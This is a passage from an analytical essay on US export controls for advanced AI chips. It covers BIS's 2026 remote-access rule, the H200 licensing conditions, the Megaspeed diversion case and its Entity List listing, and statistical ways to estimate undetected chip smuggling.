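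BIS never tested how well this would work. Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted at the time, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 headquarters requirement for an important class of data centre chips, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the requirement still applied. The guidance added that genuine data centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". During that year, exporters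 could have misread the law in good faith or used the confusion as an excuse for breaking it.

### Customer checks in exchange for chips

In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls on the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. It had normally refused licences to export them to China, but would now consider each application if the exporter met certain conditions. Several of these concern who will use the chips remotely:

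1. The exporter obtains a description of how the buyer checks its customers, and sends it to BIS.
2. It lists any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
3. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter verifies that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on models trained on the chips to users that the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.
4. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

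The laboratory chooses the sample and is not allowed to have a financial stake in the deal. However, the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, just as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform there. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, but this is a serious threat only if somebody retests a few of the chips.

The list of remote users is weaker evidence than the laboratory test, because the exporter gets it from the buyer, who has the most reason to leave names out. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's statements routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate". It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that each would take 29.7 minutes, which might be enough time to fill in the form but is hardly enough to find out who will be using a data centre in Shanghai.

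BIS kept its policy of normally refusing these chips to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur, even though American officials would probably find it easier to visit the one in Kuala Lumpur.

### The remote-access rule

BIS released the next rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when the government published it on 19 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale links this unusual arrangement to disagreement inside the government.

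The threshold for the chip supplier's licence in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is 12 million TPP. This counts only computing power that the supplier knows a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, to companies based in Macau or a country under an arms embargo, such as China. For H100s, the number of chips $n$ must therefore satisfy

$$n > \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

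Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system also exceed the threshold. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 450 days to perform $10^{25}$ operations, so the threshold is far below the computing power a frontier developer would want.

BIS adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies and use them for many separate jobs. But if it connected them for one large training run, the sites would probably count as linked.

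The main duties fall on sellers and data centres:

- The seller's questions about the data centre's customers must cover who owns or controls them. If the answers are inadequate, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt.
- The seller must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's approval.
- If a data centre crosses the threshold later, whoever makes the change, such as its owner or operator, needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips.
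- A data centre that was already providing a significant volume of computing power to such companies has 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027. Otherwise it may face future export restrictions.

BIS includes any party that makes the transfer, which avoids the gap that a duty on "the operator" alone could leave at a site like Lake Mariner. The seller also collects customer information that an American inspector could not simply demand at a foreign data centre.

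This information may still be incomplete. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. A data centre that sells through a reseller would have to find out who the reseller's customer is training models for, and it may not have that information even if it is willing to answer.

BIS also now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These reports contain the parties and their parents, the final destination, any further users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*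 (2026). They are due on the first business day of the next month.

For those recipients, the reports amount to a small chip registry that someone other than the data centre maintains. When BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries, it will consider how well each government cooperates with it on enforcement, which gives governments some reason to let American inspectors visit.

### What the rule leaves out

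The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review's account of the new thresholds points out that a chip installed there has never been exported, so the rule covers a Chinese company renting 800 chips in Malaysia but not one renting 5,000 in Texas. The government can investigate the Texas site more easily, but it would need grounds under some other law.

BIS also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for a user, but the supplier has to report the arrangement. A data centre operator can probably tell training from ordinary recommendation work by the pattern of use, but a customer that mixed the two might be hard to catch without looking at its code.

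Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia that month began requiring data centre operators to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. This resembles how BIS interprets a 2023 requirement covering chips exported "for an entity" based in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now claims that those words always included a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power.

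A site can pass one test and fail the other. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,000 to one Chinese company passes the 50% test but is at more than five times the new threshold. One with 1,000 H100s that rents out 600 is below the new threshold but fails the older test. Operators need to check both, and meeting Nvidia's condition alone would not keep them within the rules.

BIS says companies that broke the older requirement should report themselves. Many may decline, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its claims about past arrangements "contestable". Suppose an operator sees a 30% chance that BIS investigates and a 40% chance that a court then accepts BIS's reading. With a $20 million penalty, staying silent costs it

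$$0.30 \times 0.40 \times 20 = 2.4$$

million dollars on average. It would not confess unless the reduced penalty was smaller than that. An agency that changes its interpretation could get more confessions by offering an amnesty for the earlier period and keeping its penalties for what happens next.

### Whether the law covers renting

BIS has a fairly strong case for asking sellers what their chips are for, because a shipment of chips is plainly an export. Its case against the data centre is less certain, because no chip moves when an operator gives a new customer a password. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which section 1753 lets it regulate, but a court might find that this stretches the meaning of "transfer" too far.

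BIS itself seems to have doubted that it had this authority, since it supported a bill to grant it. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. The House passed it, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

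The bill's failure would not cancel the rule, but a company challenging the rule could argue that Congress had considered the power and not granted it. Courts often give such arguments limited weight, because a bill can stall for many reasons. Senators are also considering requiring the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Tracking would help find smuggled chips but would not identify who was renting chips.

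### Megaspeed, from inquiry to blacklist

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. China has denied the allegation, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. In mid-November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access* reported that the company had not been found to have broken the rules. The dates below come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, as reported by NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) and MeriTalk.

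- **2024:** The Commerce Department opens an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity in what it calls "proactive monitoring" for diverted chips.
- **May 2025:** It asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Its agents visit Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interview a senior executive. Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department afterwards takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
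- **October 2025:** The New York Times reports on the investigation.
- **16 November 2026:** The two departments publish their account, on the day BIS releases the remote-access rule.
- **23 November 2026:** The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List.

If the departments' account is right, active investigation worked at the start. BIS was looking into Megaspeed at least nine months before the press reported it. But the government's phrase "proactive monitoring" could mean anything from a systematic search of trade data to an official following up a tip.

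The inquiry was also hidden from outsiders. On 13 October 2025, Republican senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate Megaspeed, although the department had been investigating the company since the previous year. An agency has good reasons to keep a suspect's name secret, but it could still publish the number of open inquiries and how long each has lasted, so that Congress would notice if cases stalled.

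### What each source of evidence could establish

Nvidia's sales records could show how many chips Megaspeed bought, when, and perhaps through which intermediaries. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) puts the purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. If Megaspeed made nearly all of these purchases before Nvidia stopped selling to it a year later, it was buying about $400 million of chips a month. At least four months passed between the opening of the inquiry and the request to Nvidia. At that rate, Megaspeed could have bought about $1.6 billion of chips during those months, though nobody has established that any of them were diverted.

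Sales records don't show where the chips are now, but the June 2025 visit could help investigators find out. Cotton's letter, drawing on a press investigation, says American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips could have been meant for smuggling, or for installation once the building was finished. An inspector who recorded their serial numbers could return later and check which ones were gone.

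Only Singapore and Malaysia could open their customs files, which can show that goods took a different route from the one declared. Neither Nvidia nor the visit could supply that evidence. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. Singapore's police also made the visit possible. The American case therefore depends partly on countries that BIS has since put under stricter licensing and whose help it will need again.

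Investigators could learn little from this evidence about Chinese customers renting the chips remotely. They need the customer register and the usage logs for that, and none of the public accounts mentions either.

### Seventeen months without a public restriction

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the government asked for its records. The government took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia's decision probably stopped most of the supply, but it did not bind other sellers of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could have reversed it. Nvidia also has a strong interest in the outcome, since it earns money from every chip it sells.

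Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised the delay in a letter of 15 November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* summarises the reports she relied on. They allege that the Commerce Department suspended its administrative investigation in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, apparently with a senior Commerce official's permission. The Justice Department had asked to take over the case, and nobody imposed an interim export ban. Cantwell also argued that the government's 25% fee on certain chips sold to China gives it a financial reason to approve exports.

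Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that Commerce had not. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a clash with China.

A spokesperson for Lutnick declined to comment on Cantwell's letter. In a joint statement the next day, the departments praised Commerce's investigative work, said the Justice Department had taken the lead after the site visit, and promised to prosecute any crime to the full extent of the law. The departments and Cantwell seem to be describing the same handover, but they disagree over whether it was routine or a favour to Nvidia, and the statement does not show which it was. In December, Cantwell asked two Senate committees to question Lutnick at a joint hearing,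 according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

Prosecutors often have good reason to ask a regulator to wait, since an administrative case can reveal their evidence to the suspect. But a temporary export ban would have revealed little more to Megaspeed, which already knew about the investigation because officials had visited it and questioned an executive. As with Britain's gangmasters authority, the start of a criminal investigation should have prompted a recorded decision on whether to restrict the company in the meantime.

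The Megaspeed case gives little evidence that BIS lacked investigative powers. By mid-2025, BIS had the supplier's records, a site visit, an interview and foreign help. But for another 17 months it did not use a sanction it already had, much as the FCA failed to use its powers against London Capital & Finance. BIS's reluctance may have come from officials above the investigators, in which case giving the investigators more powers would not have fixed it.

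### How much the blacklist adds

The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the November 2026 entries were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The six other companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

BIS may have had to name them because a rule that would have covered many affiliates automatically was on hold. The rule, issued in September 2025, extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed firms mostly own. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, but Cantwell's letter gives the end date as 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a listed company could move its business to a new subsidiary, and BIS would have to find the subsidiary before listing it.

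Experts disagree about how much the listing affects Megaspeed in practice. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it has almost no effect. BIS left out a designation that would extend the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made abroad. Since 19 November, Megaspeed has also needed a licence for chips sent to Singapore or Malaysia. Under the listing, BIS normally refuses an application instead of judging it on its merits.

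Tom's Hardware seems to have the better argument for advanced chips. McGuire's concern is stronger for less powerful chips made abroad, which the worldwide rule may not cover. In either case, the listing does not affect the $4.8 billion of chips Megaspeed has already bought. The remote-access rule could affect them if Megaspeed serves enough Chinese customers to need a licence and wants to keep serving them after February 2027.

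### Breaches that nobody has found

Cotton's letter cites an estimate that sellers in China sold about $1 billion of controlled chips in three months of 2025. This suggests that the trade was large, but three months of sales are a poor basis for a yearly total. The figure covers sales, so it could include the same chip twice if one dealer sold it to another, and it could leave out chips that a smuggler delivered straight to a data centre.

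Physical evidence also suggests that banned chips are reaching China. Cotton cites reports of Chinese businesses that specialise in repairing them, and Tom's Hardware mentions recent Nvidia chips turning up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The repair shops are useful evidence because a chip rented in Malaysia would not need repair in China, although some of their work may be on older chips that arrived before the controls began.

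Published cases are a poor guide to how much smuggling occurs. They cover only companies that an official noticed and an agency chose to pursue. If the number of cases doubled, smuggling might have increased, or investigators might have become better at finding it. A fall to zero could likewise reflect full compliance or a lack of investigation.

Overlap between independent sources can give a rough idea of what both have missed. If customs officers find $n_1$ diverted shipments, supplier audits find $n_2$, and $m$ shipments appear on both lists, an estimate of the total is

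$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If customs finds 20 smuggled shipments, the audits find 15, and five are in both groups, the estimate is 60 shipments in total. Customs and the audits found 30 between them, so another 30 would have escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because a smuggler with convincing false papers may fool both customs and auditors. The method also fails if the two sources share tips, because they then tend to find the same shipments. In the Megaspeed case, American and Singaporean officials visited the company together. That is sensible for an investigation, but it means their findings are not independent and can't be used for this estimate.

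Random end-use checks would give a more reliable answer. If BIS drew 300 chips at random from its export records, traced every one and found them all in place, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% were missing. The records would have to include serial numbers, and host governments would have to allow visits to sites that were not under suspicion. BIS could begin with the monthly reports on American-owned data centres, but these cover the recipients it already trusts most.

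Even a perfect count of chips would not detect an illegal rental. Every chip would be where the exporter had declared it, and the data centre would pass its end-use check while a restricted customer used the machines from another country. BIS would have to learn of the breach from a seller's questions, the operator's licence application or someone who worked there. An operator that already has all the chips it needs and lies about its customers would avoid both the seller's questions and the licence application.
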